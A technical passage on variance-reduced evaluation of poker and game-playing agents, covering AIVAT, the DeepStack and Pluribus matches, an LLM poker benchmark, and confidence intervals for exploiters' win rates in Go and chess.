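3. A hand passes through *H* and continues with event *b* with probability Σ *P*(*hb*). For that event, "after" contributes Σ *P*(*hb*) × after, or Σ *P*(*hb*)*V*(*hb*). Adding up the contributions of all possible events gives Σ *P*(*he*)*V*(*he*) again.
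4. The two contributions are equal, so their difference averages zero. The same holds for the sum of all corrections in a hand.

An agent therefore can't improve its average score by adapting its play to the method. As with MIVAT, the evaluator has to fix the guesses before seeing the hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows that guesses fitted to the hands under evaluation can produce almost any conclusion.

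The probabilities, unlike the guesses, have to be right. In the version of the High/Low game where High wins 7 chips after a call, suppose the victim calls 70% of the time, so the exploiter wins 1.7 chips on average. An evaluator who believes that the victim calls half the time, and bases the guesses on this, gets exactly 1.5 from every hand. The confidence interval would then have zero width and miss the true average. An evaluator could make this mistake by using an outdated copy of the victim or the wrong settings for how it randomizes.

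### Self-play in Leduc and no-limit hold'em

Burch and colleagues first tested AIVAT under nearly ideal conditions. A near-perfect Leduc strategy played 100,000 hands against itself, and the guesses came from the same computation that had produced the strategy. The raw results had a standard deviation of 3.513 chips. MIVAT reduced it to 2.327, and MIVAT with imaginary observations reduced it to 1.928. AIVAT reduced it to 0.0064 using one player's strategy and to 0.0038 using both players' strategies.

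The drop to 0.0064 means that one corrected hand was as informative as about 300,000 ordinary ones. Burch and colleagues found it surprising that knowing one strategy was nearly as good as knowing both. Judging from the High/Low game, this may be because the unknown player was also close to equilibrium, so its random choices hardly changed the average result once AIVAT had averaged over the known player's cards.

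No-limit hold'em is a more realistic test because nobody can compute exact values for it. Burch and colleagues took their guesses from a small, simplified version of the game in which most card situations were indistinguishable. A program based on this version played itself for a million hands with stacks of 100 big blinds, and AIVAT used one copy's strategy. The last column shows how many hands each method would need for an interval of ±50 mbb/h.

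| Method | Standard deviation (chips) | In big blinds | Hands for ±50 mbb/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 25.96 | 12.98 | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 10.65 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.07 | 8.04 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 4.05 | 25,000 |

AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 3.2, so about a tenth of the hands were needed for the same precision. Detecting a true win of 50 mbb/h with 80% power would take about 51,000 hands instead of 530,000.

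The program was playing itself, so its true average winnings were zero. Chip counts gave an estimate of 19 ± 25 mbb/h, and AIVAT gave 1 ± 8. The guesses were poor enough that MIVAT cut the standard deviation by only 18%, compared with 23% when White and Bowling learned a value function from past hands. Most of AIVAT's advantage therefore came from using a player's known strategy to average over hidden cards and correct for actions.

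Knowing the second player's strategy might have helped further, but Burch and colleagues couldn't test this in no-limit because there are too many possible deals. With one known player, the evaluator considers at most 990 possible private hands on the river, after excluding the five public cards and the opponent's two. If both players are known, there are about 1.6 million ways to deal their private cards before any public cards appear.

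### DeepStack against the professionals

The best-known use of AIVAT is DeepStack's match against 33 professional players from 17 countries in late 2016. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack's actual chip winnings were 492 ± 220 mbb/h. The AIVAT estimate was 486 ± 40 mbb/h, so the program was only slightly lucky overall.

Luck mattered much more in the individual matches. In chips, Martin Sturc beat DeepStack by 515 ± 575 mbb/h and Dmitry Lesnoy beat it by 87 ± 753. By AIVAT's estimate, DeepStack was ahead of Sturc by 70 ± 119 and of Lesnoy by 411 ± 138. Of the 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, DeepStack had a significant lead over ten when measured with AIVAT, but over only four when measured in chips.

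Burch and colleagues write that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so that 44 times fewer games were needed. The published intervals imply a smaller reduction. They narrow by 82%, from ±220 to ±40, which corresponds to about 30 times fewer games, since (220/40)² ≈ 30. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a 44-fold reduction in games would have narrowed the interval to ±33. For the 11 players who finished, the same calculation gives reductions between 21-fold and 47-fold, with a median of 31. About 30 is therefore the safer figure to quote.

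AIVAT's narrower intervals are reliable only with enough hands. Gaia Freire played only 76, yet the AIVAT estimate of DeepStack's lead was 369 ± 136 mbb/h, an interval about as narrow as those for players with 3,000 hands. With the standard deviation from the whole match, the interval would have been about ±970. Freire's hands probably included none of the large, hard-to-value pots that produce most of the noise. Moravčík and colleagues claimed statistical significance only for samples of at least 3,000 hands.

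### Why the savings vary

The saving was tenfold in self-play and about thirtyfold against the professionals, partly because DeepStack supplied better guesses. Before each action, it calculates the value of every holding in that exact situation, so the evaluator can use those values directly. Schmid concludes that DeepStack's values were much closer to the true values than those from the simplified game, even though DeepStack was facing humans.

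However, the percentage reduction also depends on how noisy the chip results were before correction. The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand in DeepStack's match, nearly twice that of the self-play test, and the stacks were twice as deep. After correction, the standard deviations were almost the same, at 4.3 and 4.05 big blinds. DeepStack's better values may have kept the remaining noise low despite the noisier game, but the two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the values.

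Kim and Sandholm note that AIVAT removes more variance when the evaluator knows more of the players' strategies. The reduction also depends on how well the guesses fit the actual players, and it shrinks when one of them plays very differently from the strategy used to make the guesses.

### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* of March 2026 uses AIVAT, as evaluators now routinely do. Its near-perfect program, GTO Wizard AI, plays 5,000 hands against each language model with stacks of 200 big blinds. AIVAT uses GTO Wizard AI's strategy as the known one, because a language model doesn't output its action probabilities for every possible holding.

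The benchmark reports the parts of the AIVAT estimate separately, showing how GPT-5.4's lead of 290 mbb/h in chips became a loss of 178. Averaging over GTO Wizard AI's hidden cards reduced the lead to 55. Subtracting 96 for GPT-5.4's luck with the cards and 138 for its luck with GTO Wizard AI's choices gives the final figure, allowing for rounding. MIVAT omits the correction for the opponent's choices, which was the larger of these two.

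Those 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours. At the same price per hand, 25,000 hands would cost about $9,600, and 260,000 would cost nearly $100,000.

Provost and colleagues repeat the tenfold figure from Burch and colleagues, but the precision of their own results varied widely between models. Those results imply 95% intervals of about ±45 mbb/h for Gemini 3.1 Pro and ±256 mbb/h for GPT-4 over the same number of hands. GPT-4, which lost 1,362 mbb/h, may have played more large pots, and guesses based on near-perfect play probably fit its hands badly.

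The reported error figures are inconsistent. The main results table describes the numbers after the ± signs as the standard deviation of the match, and a more detailed table also has a column for standard deviations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the main table gives 86 mbb/h and the detailed table gives 44. The first number is about 1.96 times the second, so the first must be the half-width of a 95% interval and the second a standard error. But both tables give 37 for GPT-5.4, so one of them must be using the wrong measure.

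The detailed table ranks agents by the lower end of their 95% intervals. GPT-5.4 without reasoning, at −575 with an error of 69, ranks above an agent that always folds, whose lower end is −679. This ranking is correct if 69 is the half-width of the interval, which puts the model's lower end at −644. If 69 were a standard error, the lower end would be −710 and the model would rank below the folding agent. The 37 for GPT-5.4 with reasoning is therefore probably a half-width too.

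Li, Wang and Huang (2026) treat such numbers as standard errors in *PokerSkill*. They gave language models detailed poker rules to follow and tested the models on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7's loss fell from 170 ± 28 to 87 ± 64 mbb/h, an improvement of 83. If the ± values are standard errors, the 95% interval for the improvement is 83 ± 137, and the rules may not have helped this model. If they are half-widths of 95% intervals, the interval is 83 ± 70 and the improvement is significant. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by stating the number of hands, the standard deviation per hand and the confidence level of the interval.

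Even a precise score on this benchmark doesn't measure exploitability. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistakes. A player can choose an action that loses value even against perfect play, or choose reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it profits only from the first kind.

Language models probably make many mistakes of the second kind. When GPT-5.3 re-raises before the flop from the big blind, it almost always has one of the best starting hands, so an opponent who noticed could fold everything but strong hands. Provost and colleagues expect the models to be highly exploitable for this reason.

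GTO Wizard AI's winnings are still a valid lower bound on a model's exploitability, but the bound can be loose. For example, an agent that always folds has an exploitability of exactly 750 mbb/h, which an exploiter could win by betting every hand. GTO Wizard AI won only 646 ± 33 mbb/h against it, because near-perfect play sometimes folds weak cards before the opponent can fold.

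## Choosing strategies and a value function when the opponent is an exploiter

An evaluator who tests an exploiter against a trained victim usually has both programs, so AIVAT could correct for both players' choices and average over both players' hidden cards. But exploiters win by steering play into positions that strong players rarely reach, where a value function based on ordinary play can be badly wrong. When it is, adding a second player's strategy can make the estimate of the exploiter's winnings noisier.

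### The cost of considering every hand

To average over the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards a player can hold, the evaluator needs the player's action probabilities with every pair at every decision. A program that stores its strategy in a table can look them up, and a neural network can process all the pairs in one batch. An agent that handles one pair at a time has to repeat its calculation more than a thousand times. For language models, which Li and colleagues say cost $0.07 to $0.30 per hand, this would raise the cost to roughly $90 to $400 per hand. Each answer would also give a single action instead of a set of probabilities.

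Before each action, some exploiters, such as local best response, already calculate how often the victim would fold each possible pair of private cards to each bet under consideration. Lisý and Bowling estimate that with *k* bet sizes, this takes up to 1,326*k* + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary match, or about 74,000 times as much with 56 sizes. If the victim calculates its strategy for all pairs at once, the factor falls to about *k* + 1, or 57. The evaluator can save the victim's probabilities and reuse them in AIVAT.

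A version of AIVAT that needs less computation keeps the actual cards fixed and corrects only for the choices the players made with them. It uses the action probabilities that each agent has already calculated in order to act. If the exploiter never randomizes, its cards determine its choices, so knowing its strategy doesn't help, and this version can correct only for the victim's random choices. Local best response is such an exploiter, since it always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

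### A near-perfect agent against a random one

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on Leduc games between a near-perfect player and one that called or raised at random and never folded. The near-perfect player's true average winnings were 0.694 chips per hand. The value function came from near-perfect self-play, so it didn't fit the random player. The table shows the standard deviation over 100,000 hands and the number of hands needed for a confidence interval of ±0.05 chips.

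| Method | Standard deviation (chips) | Hands for ±0.05 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 5.76 | 51,000 |
| MIVAT | 4.41 | 30,000 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 4.30 | 28,000 |
| AIVAT, near-perfect agent's strategy known | 1.44 | 3,200 |
| AIVAT, both strategies known | 1.78 | 4,900 |
| AIVAT, random agent's strategy known | 2.98 | 13,700 |

All six averages were within 1.3 standard errors of the true value, but the poor guesses made the estimates much less precise. When the near-perfect agent played itself, AIVAT with one known strategy had reduced the standard deviation to 0.0064 chips, less than a hundredth of any figure in the table.

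The standard deviation was also twice as large when the evaluator knew only the random agent's strategy as when it knew only the near-perfect agent's. This is probably because Burch and colleagues stored each guess as an average over the cards that the known player would hold at that point in equilibrium. These were the right cards for the near-perfect agent, so the guesses were wrong only about how the random agent would continue. When the known player was the random agent, the guesses were also averaged over the wrong cards, because a raise suggests a strong hand in equilibrium but the random agent raises with any hand.

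This favors evaluating an exploiter with the victim's strategy and values from the victim's self-play. The exploiter may lead the victim to unusual positions, but the victim's strategy still determines which cards the victim is likely to hold there.

### When an extra correction adds noise

Knowing both strategies gave a noisier estimate than knowing only the near-perfect agent's. A single decision shows how this can happen. Suppose the victim calls or folds with equal probability, and a call is worth *D* chips more to the exploiter than a fold. Without a correction, the choice adds a variance of (*D*/2)². If the value function puts the difference at *G* instead, the correction leaves

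((*D* − *G*)/2)²

If the true difference *D* is 2 chips and the guess *G* is 6, the correction raises the variance from 1 to 4. It helps only if *G* is between zero and 2*D*. In general, correcting for an event replaces the variance of its true effect with the variance of the error in the guess. The same value function can therefore reduce variance when correcting for the cards but increase it when correcting for the victim's actions.

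Guesses can easily have the wrong sign when the opponent is an exploiter. Suppose an exploiter makes a certain large bet only as a bluff, so it loses chips when called. Self-play values may be based on the assumption that this bet usually means a strong hand, in which case a call would be expected to benefit the bettor. If the guess has the right size but the wrong sign, the correction quadruples the variance that the choice contributes.

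Li and colleagues give a bound on the damage. Let σ* be the standard deviation with perfect guesses, *K* the largest number of corrections in a hand, and Δ the largest error in any guess. The standard deviation with the imperfect guesses is then at most

σ* + 2*K*Δ

Knowing a second strategy removes more of the luck, which lowers σ*, but it also raises *K*. The bound is a worst case, and ordinary errors will often partly cancel.

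Li and colleagues also measured the effect of poor guesses in Leduc. They matched a strategy computed with 2,000 rounds of the algorithm CFR+ against a weaker one computed with 20. The chip results had a standard deviation of 3.97. Correcting for the cards and the stronger agent's choices reduced it to 1.80 when the value function was based on an opponent who acted at random, and to 1.40 when it gave exact values for the actual opponent. The correction removed 79% of the variance with the crude assumption of random play and 88% with exact values.

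With exact values and a correction for the opponent's choices as well, the estimate from every hand equaled the true average, apart from rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁵ chips. Correcting with the second strategy can therefore remove all the remaining noise or add to it, depending on the guessed values.

The evaluator can find out which applies by playing a pilot match whose hands don't count toward the final result. The pilot shows the standard deviation with each candidate value function, with and without the corrections for each player's choices. The evaluator can also use it to estimate a constant *c* for each set of corrections, as in the general control variate formula. A value near zero means the set isn't worth using. After the pilot, the evaluator fixes these choices and plays new hands.

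### Unequal agents in no-limit hold'em

Burch and colleagues ran a million-hand no-limit match between a weak program and a much stronger one, using the weak program's strategy and self-play values in AIVAT. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 26.3 chips to 8.3 (13.2 big blinds to 4.2), so it needed a tenth as many hands, the same reduction as when the weak program played itself. The AIVAT estimate of the weak program's loss was 55 ± 8 mbb/h, compared with 50 ± 26 from the chip results alone.

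This is encouraging, but the stronger program wasn't an exploiter. Both programs approximated perfect play, and the gap between them was small compared with the thousands of mbb/h that some exploiters win.

In the GTO Wizard Benchmark, Provost and colleagues ran simple, more extreme agents against their near-perfect program, apparently for 5,000 hands each. An agent that always checked or called lost 2,411 ± 262 mbb/h, and one that acted at random lost 2,849 ± 300. An agent that always went all-in lost more, 3,806 mbb/h, but its error was only ±43. If these errors are half-widths of 95% intervals, as they seem to be, the corrected standard deviations were about 9.5, 10.8 and 1.6 big blinds per hand.

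The all-in agent's hands are easy to value, even though it plays nothing like an equilibrium. After it bets, the opponent calls or folds, and the rest depends only on the cards. The agent that checks and calls reaches large pots over several rounds of betting, and at each step, values based on near-perfect play assume the wrong future actions for it. An exploiter that builds pots gradually is probably closer to this harder case.

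The variance reduction also differs among less extreme agents. In *PokerSkill*, Li and colleagues estimate that the benchmark's version of AIVAT reduces variance about 30-fold. The later AV-AIVAT study found reductions between 24-fold and 86-fold across 15 setups of language-model agents, with a median of 54. An evaluator should therefore use a pilot with the actual exploiter to decide how many hands to play, rather than rely on a reduction reported elsewhere.

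### The exploiter's own value network

Many methods of training an exploiter also train a value network, which predicts the exploiter's winnings from its current position. This network seems like a natural source of guesses for AIVAT, though this is inferred from the theory and not from a direct test.

The best value estimates are the true average results under the strategies the players actually use. Self-play values describe how the victim does against a copy of itself, while the exploiter's network was trained on games against this victim. Its value estimates should reflect, for example, that a certain bluff usually works. If the network overestimates every position by the same amount, the error cancels.

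The network's input normally includes only the exploiter's cards, so its estimate doesn't change when the victim is dealt a pair of aces. It has also been trained mostly on positions that the exploiter reaches, while AIVAT also needs value estimates for cards that weren't dealt and actions that nobody took. The network may be least accurate after the victim's rarest actions.

A value function trained separately could avoid the first weakness. Once both agents have stopped learning, the evaluator can have them play extra hands and train the function on the full records, with all cards visible. With a corrected standard deviation of 4 big blinds, an interval of ±50 mbb/h takes about 24,600 hands. If training reduced the standard deviation to 3, the evaluation would take about 13,800 hands, so training would save hands overall only if it used fewer than about 10,800.

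The closest evidence is a Leduc experiment by Li and colleagues, who estimated the opponent's action frequencies from hands already played and used them to update the value function. In two mismatched pairings, this closed 77% and 79% of the gap in variance between the crude value function and the exact one. However, Leduc is so small that the opponent soon reaches most positions many times, whereas most positions in no-limit hold'em never occur twice.

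### Recording the probabilities actually played

AIVAT remains unbiased even if the guesses are wrong, but only if the action probabilities are correct. Li and colleagues state that, given everything that happened before an action, including the agent's internal state, each action must have exactly the probability that the evaluator recorded.

If the evaluator records probability *p*(*a*) for action *a* and the agent actually uses *r*(*a*), the correction no longer averages zero. Its average is

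Σ [*p*(*a*) − *r*(*a*)] *V*(*a*)

where *V*(*a*) is the guess after the action. Suppose the evaluator records that the victim calls 40% of the time when it really calls 50%, and the value function puts a call at 20 big blinds more for the exploiter than a fold. The correction is then 2 big blinds too low, on average, whenever this decision comes up. If it comes up once in 100 hands, the estimate is 20 mbb/h too low, and playing more hands won't help. Averaging over hidden cards can add a further bias, since it uses the same probabilities as weights.

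The evaluator also has to decide before seeing the action whether to apply a correction. If a correction is −1 after a call and +1 after a fold, and the two actions are equally likely, leaving it out after folds would change its average from zero to −0.5.

Search during play is one way to end up with the wrong probabilities. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested a program called Pluribus against professionals in six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus has a stored strategy, the blueprint, but normally follows it only in the first betting round. In later rounds it searches for a better strategy during the hand, so the blueprint's probabilities would be wrong for most of those decisions. Pluribus also searches in the first round if an opponent's bet is far from any stored size, but if the difference is small, it rounds the bet to a nearby stored size.

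The evaluator should save the action probabilities when the agent acts, because repeating the search later may give different ones, especially if the search uses random sampling or stops after a fixed time. Pluribus computes a strategy for every pair of cards it could be holding, so its saved output also supports averaging over hidden cards. If a program searches only for the pair it holds, the evaluator has to use the version without those averages or run many more searches.

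Hidden internal state causes a less obvious error. A victim might pick an aggressive or a passive style at random before each hand, then bet 90% of the time when aggressive and 10% when passive. Half of its first decisions are bets. But once it has bet, it is probably in its aggressive style, so it bets again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. An evaluator who recorded 50% for both decisions would break the condition. Logging the style and its betting probability solves the problem. A language model's memory of earlier hands can have the same effect as a hidden style.

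Programs that rely on a simplified game also have to interpret bet sizes it leaves out, and some do this at random. Suppose a victim treats a bet of 140 chips as 100 chips 60% of the time and as 200 chips otherwise. If it folds 20% of hands to the smaller bet and 50% to the larger one, it folds 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32% of the time overall. Using only the nearest size, 100 chips, would give 20%.

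Lisý and Bowling recommend estimating such probabilities by sampling the victim's strategy many times in the same position, then drawing a new, independent sample for the action it plays. The estimates then don't reveal which action is coming, so local best response's winnings remain a valid lower bound.

AIVAT is more sensitive to sampling because it averages over hidden cards. This requires dividing one estimate by another, which introduces a bias that shrinks as the number of samples grows. A correction with the cards held fixed is still unbiased, because it only adds up the estimated probabilities, and their errors average out.

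An evaluator can check the recorded probabilities against the agent's actions. Suppose an agent bets in 5,300 of 10,000 decisions where its recorded probability of betting was 50%. That is 300 more bets than expected. The standard error is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so the excess is six standard errors and the records are almost certainly wrong.

### The Pluribus match

In its main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13. It lost 70 mbb/h in chips, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT estimate was a win of 48 mbb/h, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test and reported a *p*-value of 0.028, meaning that a program that only broke even would do at least this well 2.8% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval runs from −1 to 97 mbb/h, which just includes zero.

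The correction turns a loss into a win, but the 118 mbb/h difference between the two estimates is unremarkable. Both estimates come from the same hands, so their errors may be correlated, but the standard error of the difference must lie between 88 − 25 = 63 and 88 + 25 = 113 mbb/h. The difference is therefore between 1.0 and 1.9 standard errors. A much larger difference would have suggested wrong probabilities or a programming mistake.

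AIVAT couldn't reduce the variance in the individual professionals' results by much. Nobody knew their action probabilities, and Pluribus had little part in most of the hands they played, so AIVAT could correct mainly for the luck of the cards.

In another experiment, one professional at a time faced five copies of Pluribus, which gave Brown and Sandholm more information because they knew five of the six strategies. They also replayed each hand with a sixth copy in the human's seat and subtracted its result, which averages zero because all six players are then copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands and together lost 32.7 mbb/h, with a standard error of 14.9. The main test would have needed 2.8 times as many hands to match that precision. The extra information probably accounts for much of the difference, although the professionals and the format also differed.

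### Tuning the value function to the results

Kim and Sandholm used the published hands from the main Pluribus test to show how choosing the value function after the match can go wrong. They didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they corrected only for the cards, as MIVAT does. They gave every position its own adjustable value estimate, including positions that other cards would have led to, and tuned the estimates to make the corrected results vary as little as possible.

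All 14 players then appeared to be winning, with estimates from 2,006 to 2,064 mbb/h and standard errors between 25 and 113. They cannot all be winning, because every chip one player wins comes from another.

A single river card shows how the tuning works. Suppose 44 cards could come, and the evaluator wants to add 10 chips to the result of a hand in which the four of hearts came. Setting the guess for that card to −10.23 and all the others to zero produces a correction of +10. For any other card, the correction would have been −0.23. Over all 44 cards, the corrections still average zero:

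(10 − 43 × 0.2326)/44 ≈ 0

But the evaluator chose the guesses knowing that the four of hearts had come, so the −0.23 never applies. With thousands of adjustable guesses, an evaluator can do this for nearly every hand.

In another experiment, Kim and Sandholm tuned the value function's guesses to produce whichever conclusion they wanted. They tuned for the *t*-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error and normally counts as significant beyond about 2 in either direction. After ten rounds of tuning, they had one value function for each of the 14 players that made the player appear to have won, and another that made the same player appear to have lost. Pluribus's *t*-statistic was 93 with one and −95 with the other. All 28 results had *p*-values below 10⁻⁶³.

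Kim and Sandholm conclude that the evaluator must fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They knew of no published use of AIVAT that had broken this rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus results were correct.

The rule also applies when the only aim of tuning is to reduce the variance, as it was in the experiment where everyone won. White and Bowling train MIVAT with the same aim, but they avoid the problem by testing on separate hands. A simple function with a few dozen weights can distort the result far less than a separate guess for every position, but it can still make the standard error too small.

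An evaluator can distort the result in the same way by comparing the final estimates before choosing whose strategies to use, which corrections to keep and how to scale them. The safest approach is to make these choices in the pilot and publish the value function, or a dated fingerprint of its file, before the match. An exploiter's value network avoids this distortion if it stopped learning before the first evaluated hand. Updating it during the match is safe only if the version used for each hand has learned solely from earlier hands.

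### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Some guesses are more reliable than others, and Kim and Sandholm propose using this to reduce the noise further. Their value function gives an uncertainty along with each guess. From these they calculate a variance for each hand's corrected result, and then weight the hand by

*w* = 1/variance

The final estimate is the weighted average Σ*wx*/Σ*w*, where *x* is a hand's corrected result and *w* is its weight. If the results are independent and share the same true average, these weights give the smallest possible variance. However, Kim and Sandholm's variance includes only the uncertainty of the guesses, not the luck that the corrections don't remove.

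They applied the method to the Pluribus hands using Gaussian process regression, which predicts a value from similar examples and is less certain when there are few of them. They divided the hands into ten parts and corrected each part with a value function trained on the other nine, so no hand influenced its own correction. They also tried Bayesian ridge regression, a simpler linear method. The table shows Pluribus's estimated winnings in mbb/h.

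| Method | Weights | Estimate | Standard error | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | Equal | −70 | 88 | |
| MIVAT, White and Bowling's linear method | Equal | −98 | 85 | |
| MIVAT, Gaussian process | Equal | −25 | 99 | |
| MIVAT, Gaussian process | By uncertainty | −22 | 75 | 3 |
| MIVAT, Bayesian ridge | Equal | −80 | 83 | |
| MIVAT, Bayesian ridge | By uncertainty | 0 | 74 | 80 |
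| AIVAT | Equal | 48 | 25 | |

Weighting lowered the standard error of the Gaussian process version from 99 to 75, which cuts the number of hands needed by 43%. Kim and Sandholm emphasize this figure, but their unweighted estimate was noisier than plain chip counts, which had a standard error of 88. They had trained each value function on only 1,000 hands to reduce computing time, and its estimates were often poor. Compared with chip counts, the weighted version needs about 27% fewer hands. AIVAT, with access to Pluribus's strategy, achieved a standard error one third as large without weighting.

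The weights can also bias the estimate. Suppose an exploiter loses 0.5 big blinds per hand in small, familiar pots and wins 2 in large, unusual ones, and each kind makes up half of all hands. Its true average is 0.75 big blinds. If the small pots get a weight of 4 and the large ones a weight of 1, the weighted average is

(4 × (−0.5) + 1 × 2)/5 = 0

and the exploiter's entire advantage disappears. Kim and Sandholm show that in large samples the bias is the covariance between the weights and the results, divided by the average weight. Exploiters are especially likely to suffer from it, because they tend to win in exactly the kinds of positions that a value function knows least about.

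Kim and Sandholm argue that their regression methods avoid the bias because the uncertainty depends only on the features of a position, not on the results observed there. But those features include the size of the pot, which can affect both the uncertainty and the average winnings. They estimated the bias at 3 mbb/h for the Gaussian process and 80 mbb/h for Bayesian ridge. The second estimate is larger than the standard error of 74 mbb/h, but both are too noisy to show how large the true bias is.

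Subtracting the estimated bias from the weighted average doesn't help, because it gives back the unweighted average with its larger standard error. The difference between the two averages equals the sample covariance of the weights and results divided by the average weight, which is also the formula that estimates the bias. For Bayesian ridge, the weighted estimate is 0 and the estimated bias is 80, so subtracting gives the unweighted estimate of −80. An evaluator who wants to claim a lower bound on exploitability should use the unweighted average, since a biased estimate could exceed the exploiter's true winnings.

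## Win-or-lose games: intervals for a win rate

In Go, chess and knockout poker, each game ends in a win, a loss or sometimes a draw, so an evaluator estimates the exploiter's win rate instead of its average winnings in chips. Results are much less noisy than in no-limit hold'em, because no single game can outweigh hundreds of others. However, the normal interval fails for exploiters that win or lose nearly every game. Also, two programs that never randomize can replay the same game a thousand times.

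### The variance of a win rate

Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let *p* be the exploiter's true win rate. Squaring the scores doesn't change them, so the average squared score is also *p*. The variance is therefore

*p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variance of a single game's result, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest at *p* = ½, where it is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A 95% interval of ±5 percentage points therefore needs at most (1.96 × 0.5/0.05)², or about 385 games, and ±1 point needs at most about 9,600.

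Draws reduce the variance further. If a draw scores ½ and a share *d* of the games are drawn, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) − *d*/4, where *p* is now the average score. For example, an exploiter that wins 30 chess games, draws 44 and loses 26 scores 52%, with an interval of ±7.3 points. The same score from 52 wins and 48 losses would have an interval of ±9.8 points.

As in poker, the evaluator subtracts the value of the seat to get a lower bound on exploitability. That value averages 50% if the exploiter plays both colors equally often, so a score of 80% gives a bound of 30 percentage points. Color matters in Go, where White usually receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. A komi of 6.5 rules out draws, so one color can always win with perfect play. An exploiter that won every game playing only that color might have found no weakness.

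### Intervals near 0% and 100%

For *k* wins in *n* games, the observed win rate is *p̂* = *k*/*n*, and the normal interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

If the exploiter wins no games, this interval runs from 0% to 0%. An exploiter with a true win rate of 1% wins none of its 100 games in 37% of matches, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The formula fails because it calculates the standard error from the observed win rate, which can be much closer to zero than the true rate.

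The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead. It includes every *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. The ends of the interval solve

(*p̂* − *p*)² = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

With *z* = 1.96, the solutions of this quadratic equation are

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))]/(1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%, and its width is never zero.

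The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the win rate at which an exploiter would have a 2.5% chance of winning *k* or more games, and its upper end is the rate at which the exploiter would have a 2.5% chance of winning *k* or fewer. The interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, so it is usually a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage averages close to 95% but falls below it for some win rates.

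| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 wins in 100 | 42.2–61.8% | 42.3–61.5% | 41.8–62.1% |
| 970 wins in 1,000 | 95.9–98.1% | 95.7–97.9% | 95.7–98.0% |
| 0 wins in 200 | 0–0% | 0–1.9% | 0–1.8% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for the first two results. The 52 wins don't show that the exploiter is better than even, whichever interval the evaluator uses. Neither the Wilson nor the Clopper-Pearson interval applies directly if draws count as half points, but an evaluator who wants a safe lower bound can count draws as losses.

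When there are no wins, a simple rule gives the upper limit. An exploiter with win rate *p* loses all *N* games with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

This is a one-sided 95% limit. The upper end of a two-sided interval is about 3.7/*N*.

The limit applies only to the exploiter that played. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their first exploiter won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. After they restricted when KataGo could pass, this exploiter lost all 1,000 games, which puts its true win rate below about 0.3%. They then trained a second exploiter against the restricted version, which won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

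A perfect record is also weak evidence when the sample is small. To estimate KataGo's strength, Wang and colleagues assumed that the program ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, but as they acknowledge, the lower confidence limit for a 20–0 record is only 83.16%.

### When 1,000 games are really one

Go and chess have no dealt cards to vary the games. If neither program randomizes, they play the same moves whenever they start from the same position with the same colors. An exploiter that wins the first of 1,000 such games will win them all, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for its win rate will run from 99.6% to 100%.

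That interval is right in a narrow sense, because the exploiter does win this game every time. But the victim might have avoided the loss with a single different reply, and the other 999 games don't test this because they only repeat the first.

Partial repetition can make the interval much too narrow. Suppose an evaluator draws 40 openings at random, gives the exploiter Black in half of them and has two deterministic programs play each one 25 times. If the exploiter wins from 24 of the openings, it wins 600 of 1,000 games, and its win rate appears to be 60 ± 3%. But the 25 games from each opening are identical, so the evaluator has only 40 observations and the interval should be about ±15 points. The formula for correlated blocks, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, gives the same result. With *m* = 25 and *r* = 1, the variance is 25 times as large and the interval five times as wide.

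Random openings therefore help only if there are many of them, and they change what is being estimated to the average win rate over those openings. If every opening is so lopsided that Black always wins, an exploiter that plays each one from both sides will score exactly 50%, however weak the victim is in normal games. The evaluator should choose fairly balanced openings and treat the two games from each opening as one observation, as in duplicate poker.

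Results from forced openings may also fail to bound exploitability, because the victim might never have played into those positions. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to another team's attack, which added two stones to the board before KataGo moved. They point out that an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves has easier ways to win. A safer method is to randomize only the exploiter's early moves and let the victim answer freely. The exploiter's true score over both colors is then still a lower bound on exploitability in the ordinary game.

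Another remedy is to have the programs sample their moves. KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and counts how often it visits each one. It can then choose a move with probability proportional to

(number of visits)^(1/*τ*)

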